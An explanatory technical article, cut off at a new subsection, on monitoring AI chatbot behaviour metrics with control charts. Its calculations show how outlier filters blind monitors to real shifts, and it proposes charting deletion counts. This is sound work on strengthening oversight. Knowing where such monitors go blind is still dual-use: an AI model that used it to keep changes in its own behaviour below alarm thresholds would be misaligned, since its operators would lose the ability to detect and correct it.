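# Whether removing outliers before monitoring hides real shifts in AI behaviour metrics

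## Metric streams, control charts and the ways outliers are removed

Operators track the behaviour of AI systems through numbers computed from the systems' outputs, such as the share of requests a chatbot refuses, the length of its answers or a grade for their quality. A sequence of such numbers over time is a metric stream. The methods for deciding when a stream has changed come from statistical process control, which Walter Shewhart began at Bell Labs in the 1920s to improve the reliability of telephone equipment. His control chart plots a metric against two limits and raises an alarm when a value falls outside them. Extreme values set off false alarms, so operators often remove them first. But an extreme value may also be the first sign of a real change, and removing it then delays or prevents the alarm.

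Suppose a company grades its chatbot's conversations from 0 to 100 and records the average each day. For two months the daily score has stayed around 80, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 2. Then one day it is 71. The engineer on duty can delete the value as a glitch, which takes a second and keeps the dashboard smooth, or read the conversations behind it, which takes an afternoon and may reveal only a broken logging script. The right choice depends on what caused the low score, which nobody knows yet.

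### Rates, lengths and scores

Some metrics are rates, like the daily refusal rate, and some are lengths, usually in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Others are quality scores, which often come from a second language model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a setup in which a grading model scores each interaction, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean, and an on-call team gets an alert when the mean drifts down. The grading model's provider can update it without notice, so a falling score may mean that the chatbot got worse or that the grader got stricter.

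Grading models also sometimes fail to return a grade. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of such graders, 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet about medical search results produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. A script that keeps only readable grades would have discarded 417 of these calls before anyone had chosen a rule for outliers. The missing grades were not random, since on the same prompts Claude Opus refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku refused none. *JudgeSense* treats refusal as a separate outcome because rewording a prompt can change whether the grader answers.

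Many of these metrics have long tails, meaning that extreme values occur more often than they would under a normal distribution. The length of an answer, for example, cannot fall below zero, but a model stuck in a loop can write until it reaches its token limit. Rates of rare events are lopsided too. If a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 2,000 and a team grades 1,000 conversations a day, the expected count is 0.5 failures a day with a standard deviation of 0.71, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 2.6. Even if nothing has changed, the count will exceed that limit, with three or more failures, on about one day in 70, compared with one in 740 under a normal distribution. There is no lower limit because it would be negative.

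Averaging a metric over a day brings it closer to a normal distribution. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, note that aggregation removes noise but loses information, and advise against aggregating too much. A metric's daily average can still be 80 when a few conversations go badly wrong.

Some monitors compare whole distributions instead of averages. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, commercial monitoring tools have settled on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous metrics and the Population Stability Index for discrete ones. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes keeping the baseline distribution of responses and measuring later change as a distance from it. These comparisons can also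 miss extreme changes in a small share of responses. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the gap between the underlying distributions cannot exceed the share of values that changed. If one answer in a hundred turns bizarre, that gap is at most 0.01, however bizarre the answers are.

### The alarm time

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form of a monitor. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt with its context, a response, and whatever feedback follows from a user or a tool. A scoring rule turns the interaction, given the history before it, into one number $Z_t$, which may stand for reliability, safety, agreement with users' corrections or some other property. The monitor raises its alarm at the time

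$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\},$$

that is, at the first moment when a detection statistic $W_t$, computed from the scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. In the simplest model the scores follow one distribution, $F_0$, before an unknown change time $\kappa$ and another, $F_1$, after it. The operator wants few alarms before $\kappa$ and a short wait after it. Xie adds that conversations depend on earlier ones, so that for language models the more relevant question is whether the distribution of each score *given the past* has changed.

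Outlier removal adds a step between $Z_t$ and $W_t$. The statistic is then computed from altered scores, or from fewer of them, so a threshold chosen for the raw stream no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate.

### Three charts

The classical charts differ in their choice of $W_t$. All of them need a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$ that describe normal behaviour. It helps to express each value $x_i$ as a number of standard deviations from the mean, $y_i = (x_i - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$. The settings below come from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook on quality control.

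A **Shewhart chart** judges each value (or each small group's average) on its own. It raises an alarm when $|y_i| > 3$. For the chatbot, the limits are 74 and 86, so the 71 raises an alarm the same day.

An **EWMA chart** follows an exponentially weighted moving average,

$$z_i = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) z_{i-1}, \qquad z_0 = \mu_0,$$

in which $\lambda$ is the weight of the newest value and older values fade by a factor of $1-\lambda$ at each step. Its limits are

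$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma_0\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2i}\right]}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, the chatbot's limits settle at about 78.04 and 81.96. If the average was 80 on Monday, Tuesday's score of 71 lowers it to 78.2, just inside the limits. Suppose Wednesday's score is 76.8, which is only 1.6 standard deviations below the mean and not unusual by itself. The average then drops to 77.9, which is below the lower limit and triggers an alarm.

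A **CUSUM chart** adds up deviations beyond a small allowance $k$, with one sum for each direction:

$$C_i^+ = \max[0,\; y_i - k + C_{i-1}^+], \qquad C_i^- = \max[0,\; -y_i - k + C_{i-1}^-].$$

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to catch, so $k = 0.5$ for a shift of one standard deviation, often with $h = 5$. The 71 lies 4.5 standard deviations below the mean and raises the lower sum from zero to 4.0. Wednesday's 76.8 raises it to 5.1, above the threshold of 5.

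The two charts with memory, EWMA and CUSUM, are useful when no single value is extreme. In the textbook's demonstration, the mean of a simulated stream rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh value. None of the next eight values crosses the Shewhart limits, but the EWMA chart signals at the tenth value and the CUSUM chart at the twelfth.

Run rules are an older way to make a Shewhart chart take earlier values into account. The Western Electric company published a set in 1956, and Lloyd Nelson published a list of eight in 1984. Nelson's list includes nine values in a row on the same side of the mean, six in a row that steadily rise or fall, and two out of three beyond two standard deviations on the same side. Each added rule is another way to raise a false alarm, which is why *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends EWMA and CUSUM charts for live monitoring.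 The effect of outlier removal on run rules also depends on the method. Replacing an extreme value with a milder one on the same side of the mean leaves a nine-in-a-row count unchanged, but deleting it shortens the run by one.

### Average run length

The standard measure of a chart is its average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations until an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed (in-control) and short after a shift (out-of-control), when it measures the detection delay. For a Shewhart chart on independent, normally distributed values the calculation takes one line. Each value falls outside the limits with some fixed probability $p$, and the ARL is $1/p$. With three-sigma limits and no shift, $p = 0.0027$ and the ARL is 370. After a shift of one standard deviation the nearer limit is only two standard deviations away, $p$ rises to 0.0228, and the ARL falls to 44.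 The other charts need numerical methods, and *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, three-sigma | EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.9589 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in-control) | 370.4 | 370.4 | 465.5 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
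| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Two procedures can be compared fairly only if they have the same in-control ARL. The Shewhart chart and the EWMA chart with λ = 0.4 both average about 370 observations between false alarms, so the EWMA chart is faster at detecting a shift of one standard deviation, taking 12.7 observations on average against 43.9 for the Shewhart chart. If the in-control ARLs differ, a chart can look better just because of where its limits are set. Widening the Shewhart limits from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations raises the in-control ARL from 370 to about 2,150, but it also raises the average delay in detecting the same shift from 44 observations to about 161.

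The same condition applies to outlier filters. Filtering the live stream reduces false alarms, but so does widening the control limits. A fair comparison therefore sets a filtered chart against an unfiltered one whose limits are widened to give the same false alarm rate.

An ARL of 370 may allow more false alarms than it suggests. Run lengths vary widely around this mean, and such a chart has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in its first 100 observations. That is tolerable for a daily score, but on a stream that scores each of 10,000 conversations a day, the same limits give about 27 false alarms every day. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that published ARLs usually assume the shift occurs at the very start of monitoring, which makes some methods look better than they are. They add that the measure suits a process that stops at an alarm, as a production line might, better than one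 that continues regardless.

Some monitors in use don't control how often they raise false alarms. Li tested what he calls the industry default for monitoring a grading model, which reruns a z-test (a check of whether a mean has moved further than chance would explain) at the 5% level whenever a new observation arrives. It raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. That many false alarms gives a team a strong reason to start deleting extreme values, even though the repeated testing is at fault.

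### A fault, an event or the start of a shift

NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, defines an outlier as an observation "an abnormal distance from other values" and leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. This definition does not address cause. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations*, an industrial standard, distinguishes two causes. The value may be an extreme case of ordinary chance, in which case it belongs in the data. It may also result from a departure from procedure or a recording error, in which case an investigation may lead to its rejection, "though not necessarily so".

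That division suits a single sample, where order does not matter. In a stream the order does matter, and it brings in a further possibility. The 71 could have come about in any of these ways:

- **A measurement fault.** The grader timed out and the logging script recorded the missing grades as zeros. If other conversations scored 80 as usual, one in nine would have to read zero to pull the average down to 71.
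- **A real one-off event.** A crowd of users tried hostile prompts for a day, or the day's requests happened to be unusually hard. The low grades are correct, and by Wednesday the score is back at 80.
- **The start of a shift.** A new model version went live on Tuesday morning and handles one class of request badly. Later days may look milder than the first, but the mean has moved for good.

On Tuesday evening, the stream holds the same number in all three cases. Logs can expose the fault, and later values will distinguish the event from the shift if they reach the detector. An extreme value in a long-tailed metric can occur by chance, so Quality Digest, a trade magazine, overstates the case for such metrics when it treats outliers as signs of systematic change, each with a dominant cause worth finding. NIST grants that outliers "are often bad data points", but still advises finding out why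 they appeared, and whether similar values are likely to recur, before considering removing them.

A change in the grading model fits none of the three neatly because it is a measurement fault that lasts. It shifts the metric while the chatbot stays the same, and deleting outliers does not help. Li's remedy is to have the current grader re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect those examples, so any movement in their scores must come from the grader.

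Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for detecting isolated outliers and passing disturbances, and EWMA or CUSUM charts for small and moderate lasting shifts. They also support the common advice to run both types together. If a single day of harmful answers matters in itself, that day's extreme value is the only signal, and later values won't reveal the event if it is deleted.

### Baseline data and live stream

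Statisticians use control charts in two phases. In Phase I, the baseline period, the analyst collects past data, checks that the process was stable and estimates its mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In Phase II, the monitoring period, the analyst compares each new value with limits calculated from those estimates. Analysts can remove outliers in either phase, but the effects differ.

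Removing some data from the baseline period is good practice. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe removing data that correspond to an *identified and removable* cause as an integral part of Phase I. If the 71 was a logging fault and stays in a 60-day baseline, it raises the estimated standard deviation from 2 to about 2.3 and reduces the lower limit from 74 to about 73, so the chart is slower to detect later problems. But they also warn that removing valid values biases the estimates. Trimming real extremes makes the estimated standard deviation too small and the limits too tight. If the estimate is 10% too low, the nominal three-sigma limits are at 2.7 true standard deviations, and the in-control average run length of a Shewhart chart drops from 370 to 144.

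Removing outliers during the monitoring period suppresses both false and true alarms, while removing them from the baseline tightens the control limits and causes more false alarms. A team tired of those false alarms may then start to filter the live stream.

Zwetsloot and colleagues place one kind of exclusion earlier still, in a preparatory Phase 0, where the analyst decides which data belong to the process. Their examples include posts by bots in a study of social media and vibration readings from machines under maintenance. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be automated test traffic. Such a rule excludes values by source, regardless of size, so it removes ordinary and extreme values alike and cannot selectively remove the start of a shift.

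### Deletion, clipping and flagging

The simplest filter is **deletion by a fixed limit**. The limit may be a number of standard deviations or one of the "fences" of a box plot. NIST places the inner fences 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles and the outer fences 3 beyond them (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data). In NIST's example of 90 values, the quartiles are 429.75 and 742.25, the upper inner fence is at 1,211, and one value, 1,441, falls beyond it. The inner fences cut off 0.7% of clean data on a bell curve and 4.8% on an exponential distribution, a simple model of a long-tailed length. If the filter deletes everything beyond three standard deviations and a Shewhart chart's alarm limit is also three standard deviations, no value can ever set off the alarm.

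**Deletion by a rolling median** uses a limit that moves with the data. The filter finds the median of a window of recent values and their typical distance from it, then drops a new value that lies too many such distances away. Slow drift passes through because the median drifts too. If the window covers the previous seven days, including deleted values, the filter deletes the first four days after a sudden large shift because the median still reflects the old level. On the fifth day, most values in the window are at the new level, so the median jumps and the filter accepts that level from then on. If the window holds only values that passed, the median stays at the old level, and the filter can go on deleting the new level indefinitely.

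**Clipping**, or Winsorizing, replaces any value beyond a cap with the cap itself. With a cap at three standard deviations, the 71 enters the calculation as 74, which is still a low score but a less extreme one. The cap has to lie beyond the limit of any Shewhart chart on the same stream, for the same reason as before. Suppose the chatbot's score stays at 76.8 from Wednesday on. With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM chart above raises its alarm on the second day of the shift if the 71 is left unchanged, on the fourth if it is clipped and on the sixth if it is deleted. Some detectors include such a cap in their own statistic and need no separate cleaning step.

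Transforming the data can act as unannounced clipping. A logarithm or power transformation pulls in a long tail so that the metric's distribution looks more like a bell curve. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite work showing that such transformations can mask informative outliers when applied before anyone has checked the process for stability.

**Flagging** marks a suspect value and keeps it. Outsourced Pharma's *Identifying Outliers In Process Data Using Visual And Analytical Techniques*, a trade article on drug manufacturing, gives a common version of the rule, which is to never delete a confirmed outlier but to exclude it from later calculations and document its cause and the method that identified it. This protects the record and is sound in the baseline period. In the live stream, however, excluding a value affects the detector in the same way as deleting it, even if the value is still in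 a database.

Flagging outliers helps detection only if the flags are counted. If scores for single conversations follow a bell curve, a three-sigma rule flags about 27 in 10,000 when nothing is wrong, give or take 5. Sixty flags in a day of 10,000 conversations would be a clear signal, even if the average of the remaining scores had not moved. The daily count is itself a metric stream, with its own baseline and control limits.

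## Calculating how much of a shift survives an outlier filter

An idealised model makes it simple to calculate the effect of deleting values beyond a fixed limit. Before the shift, every value in the metric stream is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A filter deletes every value beyond ±3 and passes the rest to a control chart. The mean then rises permanently by $d$ standard deviations, while the spread and the filter's limits stay the same. For the chatbot with a daily score of 80 and a standard deviation of 2, the filter keeps scores between 74 and 86, and $d = 3$ means a lasting rise of six points. The model is symmetric, so the results also apply to a fall.

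The figures below are calculated, not measured from a real stream. Real metrics often have longer tails, and their values depend on earlier ones, so the pattern across shifts matters more than any single figure.

### What the filter keeps

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal value falls below $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ the height of the bell curve at $x$. After the shift, a new value equals $d + z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. The filter keeps it if $-3 < d + z < 3$, which is the same as $-3-d < z < 3-d$. The share retained is therefore

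$$r = \Phi(3-d) - \Phi(-3-d).$$

The mean of the retained values depends on the average of $z$ over that interval. The slope of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\varphi(z)$, so the integral of $z\varphi(z)$ from $a$ to $b$ is $\varphi(a) - \varphi(b)$. Dividing by $r$ and adding $d$ gives the retained mean,

$$m = d - \frac{\varphi(3-d) - \varphi(3+d)}{r}.$$

A similar integral gives the standard deviation of the retained values.

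| Shift $d$ | Share retained $r$ | Retained mean $m$ | Standard deviation of retained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 2.47 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.63 | 0.34 |

The filter barely affects a shift of one standard deviation. As the shift grows, the retained mean approaches but never reaches three standard deviations, so shifts of four and five look almost alike in the retained data. The retained values also become less scattered. If the chatbot's score fell from 80 to 70, the filter would keep about one day in 44, and the scores on those days would average 74.7 with less than half their usual scatter. Someone looking only at those scores would see a fall of about five points, half the real one.

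### A Shewhart chart behind the filter

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses the same expression as $r$ for the probability that a Shewhart chart misses a shifted value. The expressions match exactly because the filter and the chart have the same limits. These shared limits also mean that the chart can never alarm after filtering, however large the shift.

A team might calculate the control limits from filtered data instead. Filtering reduces the baseline standard deviation to 0.987, which puts the limits at about ±2.96. An alarm is now possible, but only for a value between 2.96 and 3.00, which exceeds the control limit but still passes the filter. After a shift of three standard deviations, 1.6% of observations fall in that range, so the average delay is about 62 observations, compared with 2 on the unfiltered chart. After a shift of five, the average delay is about 480 observations,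 while the unfiltered chart almost always signals at the first.

The filtered chart raises fewer false alarms, about one in 2,640 observations instead of one in 370. An unfiltered chart with limits at ±3.55 has the same false-alarm rate, but it detects the shift of three after 3.5 observations on average, a small fraction of the filtered chart's delay.

Run rules can still raise an alarm after filtering because they respond to values inside the limits. One such rule signals when two out of three successive values lie beyond two standard deviations on the same side. After a shift of three standard deviations, 68% of the retained values lie between 2 and 3, and the rule needs about three retained values, or six observations in all. After a shift of five, nearly every retained value lies in that range, but the filter retains so few that the rule takes about 94 observations. The rule that signals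 after nine successive values on one side takes about 18 observations after a shift of three and about 400 after a shift of five.

Charts of group averages can also work, provided that the filter acts on single values before averaging. Suppose a chart plots averages of 25 conversation scores. Its three-sigma limits are ±0.6, since averaging 25 independent values divides the standard deviation by five. If the single scores shift by one, the retained scores average 0.94, and the first group has about a 96% chance of crossing the limit, compared with 98% without a filter. A shift of five is harder to handle because 56% of groups would have no retained scores. If the filter instead deletes group averages beyond three of their own standard deviations, it again removes every point that would cross the chart's limits.

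### The delay of a CUSUM chart

A CUSUM chart can still raise an alarm behind the filter. With an allowance of 0.5, each retained value adds $m - 0.5$ to the upper sum on average. Only a share $r$ of observations is retained, so the sum grows by $(m - 0.5)r$ per observation. With a threshold of 5, the approximate delay is

$$\frac{5}{(m - 0.5)\,r}.$$

Without the filter, the same reasoning gives $5/(d - 0.5)$. The table compares the two formulas with the exact unfiltered run lengths from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The table's last column gives the average wait for three retained values, which is $3/r$.

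| Shift | Unfiltered, approximate | Unfiltered, exact | Filtered, approximate | Wait for three retained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 103 | 132 |

The filter slows detection most for the largest shifts. It adds 15% to the approximate delay for a shift of one standard deviation, nearly triples it for a shift of three, and multiplies it by more than 90 for a shift of five. With the filter, the chart is fastest at detecting shifts a little above two standard deviations. Detection slows for larger shifts because the filter removes too many observations for the larger contribution from each remaining one to make up for the loss.

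The simple formula ignores overshoot, meaning that the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund that allows for this:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{2\Delta b - 1 + e^{-2\Delta b}}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average step, here $d - 0.5$. The 1.166 raises the threshold to account for overshoot. For an unfiltered shift of one the formula gives 10.3, close to the exact 10.4. The simple formula is also close there, partly because it ignores the resets to zero as well, and the two errors nearly cancel.

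With filtered data, the omission matters more for large shifts. The filter retains no value above 3, so each step adds at most 2.5 to the sum, and two steps cannot take it above 5. A chart that starts from zero therefore needs at least three retained values to signal. For shifts of four and five, the average wait for three retained values is longer than the delay the formula gives, so 16 and 103 are underestimates. Clipping avoids this wait because a clipped value still adds 2.5 to the sum.

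A head start shortens the wait but does not remove it. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes this adjustment, due to Lucas and Crosier, which starts the sums at half the threshold after a restart. It reduces the average delay for a shift of one from 10.4 to 6.35 observations and the in-control run length from 465 to 430. A team could restart its chart this way with every new model version. With the filter in place, the chart would then need at least two retained values instead of three, so the average wait after a shift of five would be 88 observations.

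The filter has little benefit if the data are clean. When nothing has changed, it deletes only 27 values in 10,000 and lengthens the CUSUM chart's in-control run by roughly a fifth. Raising the chart's threshold from 5 to about 5.2 lengthens the run by a similar amount. This delays detection of a shift of one standard deviation by about 0.4 observations, and of larger shifts by less.

The case for filtering is stronger when the stream contains measurement faults. If a broken script records a daily score of zero, and that value lies 40 standard deviations below the mean, any sensible threshold will trigger an alarm. Davies, Fried and Gather report in *Robust signal extraction for on-line monitoring data* that intensive care monitors give so many false warnings that medical staff are less willing to accept them. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) warns that false signals can reduce a chart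 to a formality, but also that charts built to resist outliers usually take longer to detect real causes. It proposes adaptive charts to recover part of the lost speed.

### Replacing a value instead of leaving a gap

Some software replaces outliers with normal values. MathWorks' *hampel* function replaces a suspect value with the median of its neighbours. SAS's *The Hampel identifier* describes the same practice and calls it the Hampel filter. Replacement keeps the series complete, which is convenient for plots and for methods that cannot handle gaps.

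For a CUSUM chart, however, replacement is worse than deletion. If the filter replaces each outlier with the baseline median, 0, each replacement lowers the upper sum by the allowance of 0.5, whereas deletion leaves the sum unchanged. With replacement, the average step per observation is $rm - 0.5$, ignoring resets at zero.

After a shift of three, that step is 0.60, and the approximate delay rises from 5.9 observations to 8.3. After a shift of four, the step is −0.11, so the sum tends to fall back to zero. An alarm then requires several retained values close together, which for a shift of five happens only about once in 10,000 observations. The plot would show an almost unbroken line at the old level, whereas deleting the outliers would leave visible gaps.

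### The EWMA chart

The EWMA chart from the previous section has a weight of 0.2 and a limit that settles at 0.98 standard deviations. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) calls 0.2 a robust default for routine monitoring in short production runs, with 0.1 as an option when a very small, persistent shift is likely. After $k$ retained values, the expected moving average is

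$$m(1 - 0.8^k).$$

Solving for the $k$ at which this reaches 0.98 and dividing by $r$ gives the approximate delay. For shifts of two, three, four and five, it is 4.5, 5.3, 14 and 92 observations with the filter, and the same approximation gives 3.0, 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0 without it. As with the CUSUM figures, the weakness is that $k$ need not be a whole number. Starting from zero, one retained value can raise the average to 0.6 at most, so the chart needs at least two to reach 0.98. After a shift of five, retaining two values takes 88 observations on average.

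The approximation fails for a shift of one. The expected average levels off at 0.94, just below the limit, which would imply that the chart never signals. But the moving average has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so it soon crosses the limit by chance. This variation also explains why the exact unfiltered delay is only 10.4 observations, even though the unfiltered mean is just above the limit.

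### Changes in spread and rare extremes

A metric's spread can change while its mean stays the same. Suppose a new model version makes the chatbot erratic, doubling the standard deviation of its scores and quadrupling their variance. The filter then deletes 13.4% of values. The remaining values have a variance of 2.21, compared with 0.97 for filtered baseline data, so the fourfold rise appears as about 2.3-fold. Further increases become steadily harder to see. Even if the scores were spread so widely that every value between −3 and 3 was equally likely, the retained variance would be only 3.

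*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends a separate chart for spread, based on work by Douglas Hawkins. It converts each standardized value $y$ into

$$v = \frac{\sqrt{|y|} - 0.822}{0.349},$$

which averages zero in normal operation and rises when the values spread out. A CUSUM chart of $v$, with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 6, detects a 50% rise in the standard deviation after 19.4 observations on average. When the standard deviation doubles, $v$ averages 0.98 without the filter but only 0.62 with it. The simple delay formula gives about 8 observations in the first case and 19 in the second. The filter therefore makes a doubling of the standard deviation about as slow to detect as an unfiltered rise of half that size.

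The filter can remove rare extreme outputs completely. Suppose the chatbot begins to fail in one conversation in 100, and each failure scores ten standard deviations below the mean. Across all conversations, the mean falls by only 0.1 standard deviations, but the variance nearly doubles. The filter deletes every failure and treats the other conversations as before, so the retained scores have the same distribution as they did before the failures began. No chart of those scores can detect the change, however long it runs. The change appears only in the share of deleted values, which rises from 0.27% to 1.27%.

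### Filters that move with the data

How long a rolling filter takes to accept a new level depends on which values it learns from and how it summarises them.

If the filter uses the median of all recent raw values, including those it deleted, it accepts a large step after about half a window. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) uses a moving median to roughly estimate the level of a series with abrupt changes, and explains that the median follows the level to which more than half of the window belongs. A filter that compares each new value with the median of the previous $2q + 1$ values will therefore delete the first $q + 1$ values after a large step. For a window of seven, this gives the four deleted days of the earlier example. With a window of 51, the width in that paper, a live filter would delete 26 values, or almost four weeks of daily scores.

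Centring the window on each value does not avoid the delay. By default, MathWorks' function compares each value with three neighbours on either side. At the first value after a step, four of the seven values belong to the new level, so the filter keeps it, but only once the three later values have arrived. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026), which smooths a classifier's outputs with a centred window of five, gives the delay as two time steps. It suggests a window of past values only when an application needs "strictly zero latency". Such a filter produces an output at once, but a median of the latest five values moves to the new level only when the third value from that level arrives, so a real step still appears two steps late.

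Short disturbances vanish for the same reason. A median filter reliably removes a departure that fills less than half its window, so on a daily metric, a seven-day median would remove a real three-day episode of bad answers. *Detecting individual internal displacements following a sudden-onset disaster using time series analysis* (2019), which looks for people's moves in mobile phone records, applies a median filter repeatedly until the data stop changing. It overstates the effect by claiming that the filter removes any departure shorter than its window if the values around it are clean. In its own example, the values 3 and 1 stand among zeros and the window has three places. The windows centred on them contain 0, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 0, and both have a median of 1, so a two-value departure survives.

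A filter based on a rolling mean and standard deviation deletes less of a large step than one based on a rolling median. SAS gives the classical rule, which marks a value more than three moving standard deviations from the moving mean. After a large step, the first values from the new level inflate the standard deviation, and the rule soon stops rejecting the values that follow. If $j$ of the previous $w$ values belong to the new level, the next one lies about $\sqrt{(w-j)/j}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is no longer above three once $j$ reaches a tenth of $w$. With a window of 50, the rule deletes about five values, whereas a median would delete about 25. The rule is also worse at catching faults, because they inflate the standard deviation too. If the window includes the value under test and holds ten values or fewer, no value can be more than three standard deviations from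 the mean, however extreme it is.

*Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) notes that standard median filters remove outliers and preserve level shifts but misrepresent linear trends. This error is harmless if the trend is slow. If a metric rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, the median of the previous seven days is 0.4 standard deviations below today's expected value, well within a limit of three. Even then, the control chart needs a fixed baseline. If its centre line follows the same rolling median, the line moves with the trend and the chart may never raise an alarm.

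**Lockout**, in which the filter goes on rejecting a new level, can occur when it learns only from values it has accepted. Engineers have a good reason to choose this design, since it stops faults from distorting the estimate of normal behaviour. But if the limits start at ±3, the wait for the first accepted value grows steeply with the size of the shift:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Average wait for the first accepted value |
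|---|---|
| 5 | 44 observations |
| 6 | 741 observations |
| 7 | about 32,000 observations |
| 8 | about 3.5 million observations |

A median of seven accepted values moves only after four of them come from the new level. After a shift of five standard deviations, the filter would therefore take about 176 observations to recover. After a shift of eight, it would in practice never recover. If the chatbot's daily score fell from 80 to 64 and stayed there, the average wait for one accepted value would be about 9,500 years.

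The usual solution is a rule that treats a series of rejected values as evidence of a shift. One package on CRAN, the R software archive, includes a filter that automatically replaces outliers and also detects shifts. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when the filter deletes two successive values that are both too high or both too low. In the normal model, this happens about once in 275,000 observations if nothing has changed. After a shift of five standard deviations, it takes 2.1 observations on average, far fewer than the filtered CUSUM chart needs. However, a fault that lasts for two readings would also trigger the alarm.

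### Charting the number of deletions

In all of these cases, the values that the filter deletes contain the evidence that the retained values lack. The remedy is to chart the daily number of deletions, as with flags. Suppose a filter processes $n$ values a day and deletes each with probability $p_0$ in normal operation. If the values are independent, the daily count follows a binomial distribution, and its upper three-sigma limit is

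$$np_0 + 3\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}.$$

For 10,000 conversation scores a day and $p_0 = 0.0027$, the expected count is 27 and the limit is 42.6, so 43 deletions raise an alarm. The expected counts after each kind of change show how sensitive this chart is:

| Change in the conversation scores | Expected deletions per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Mean shifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 64 |
| Mean shifts by 1 | 228 |
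| Mean shifts by 3 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 1,336 |
| 1% of outputs become extreme | 127 |

Each of these changes would probably raise an alarm on the first day. The rare extremes, which were undetectable in the retained scores, push the number of deletions to almost three times the limit.

Counting deleted high and low values separately helps to identify the cause. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, almost all of the 228 deletions are high values. If the standard deviation doubles, the filter deletes about 668 high values and 668 low ones. A change in the chatbot and a lasting fault in the measurement can produce the same counts, so someone still has to look at a sample of the deleted conversations. Grades missing because the grading model refused or returned a malformed reply need a separate count.

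The three-sigma formula is less reliable for small expected counts. With 1,000 scores a day, the expected number of deletions is 2.7 and the limit is 7.6. As with other rare events, the distribution is lopsided, and eight or more deletions occur by chance about once in 150 days. A better method is to choose an acceptable daily false-alarm probability $\alpha$ and use the binomial distribution directly. The alarm count is then the smallest whole number $c$ for which

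$$\sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_0^k (1-p_0)^{n-k} \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.002$, this gives an alarm at nine deletions, which would occur by chance about once in 500 days.

$p_0$ should come from the baseline period, because long-tailed metrics exceed a three-sigma cut more often than normally distributed ones. With an exponential distribution, 1.8% of values exceed the cut, or 183 deletions in 10,000, and the limit rises to about 223. Conversations may also be related, as when one user sends hundreds of similar prompts. The daily counts then vary more than the binomial formula allows, so a limit based on their past variation is safer.

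With only one value a day ($n = 1$), the binomial limit is 0.16, so a single deletion raises an alarm. A chart of deletions then gives the same alarms as the original Shewhart chart without a filter.

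## Simulations of cleaning the baseline data

Cleaning the baseline, unlike filtering the live stream, tightens the control limits and so triggers alarms earlier. This helps if the deleted values were faults, but causes false alarms if they were valid.

### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

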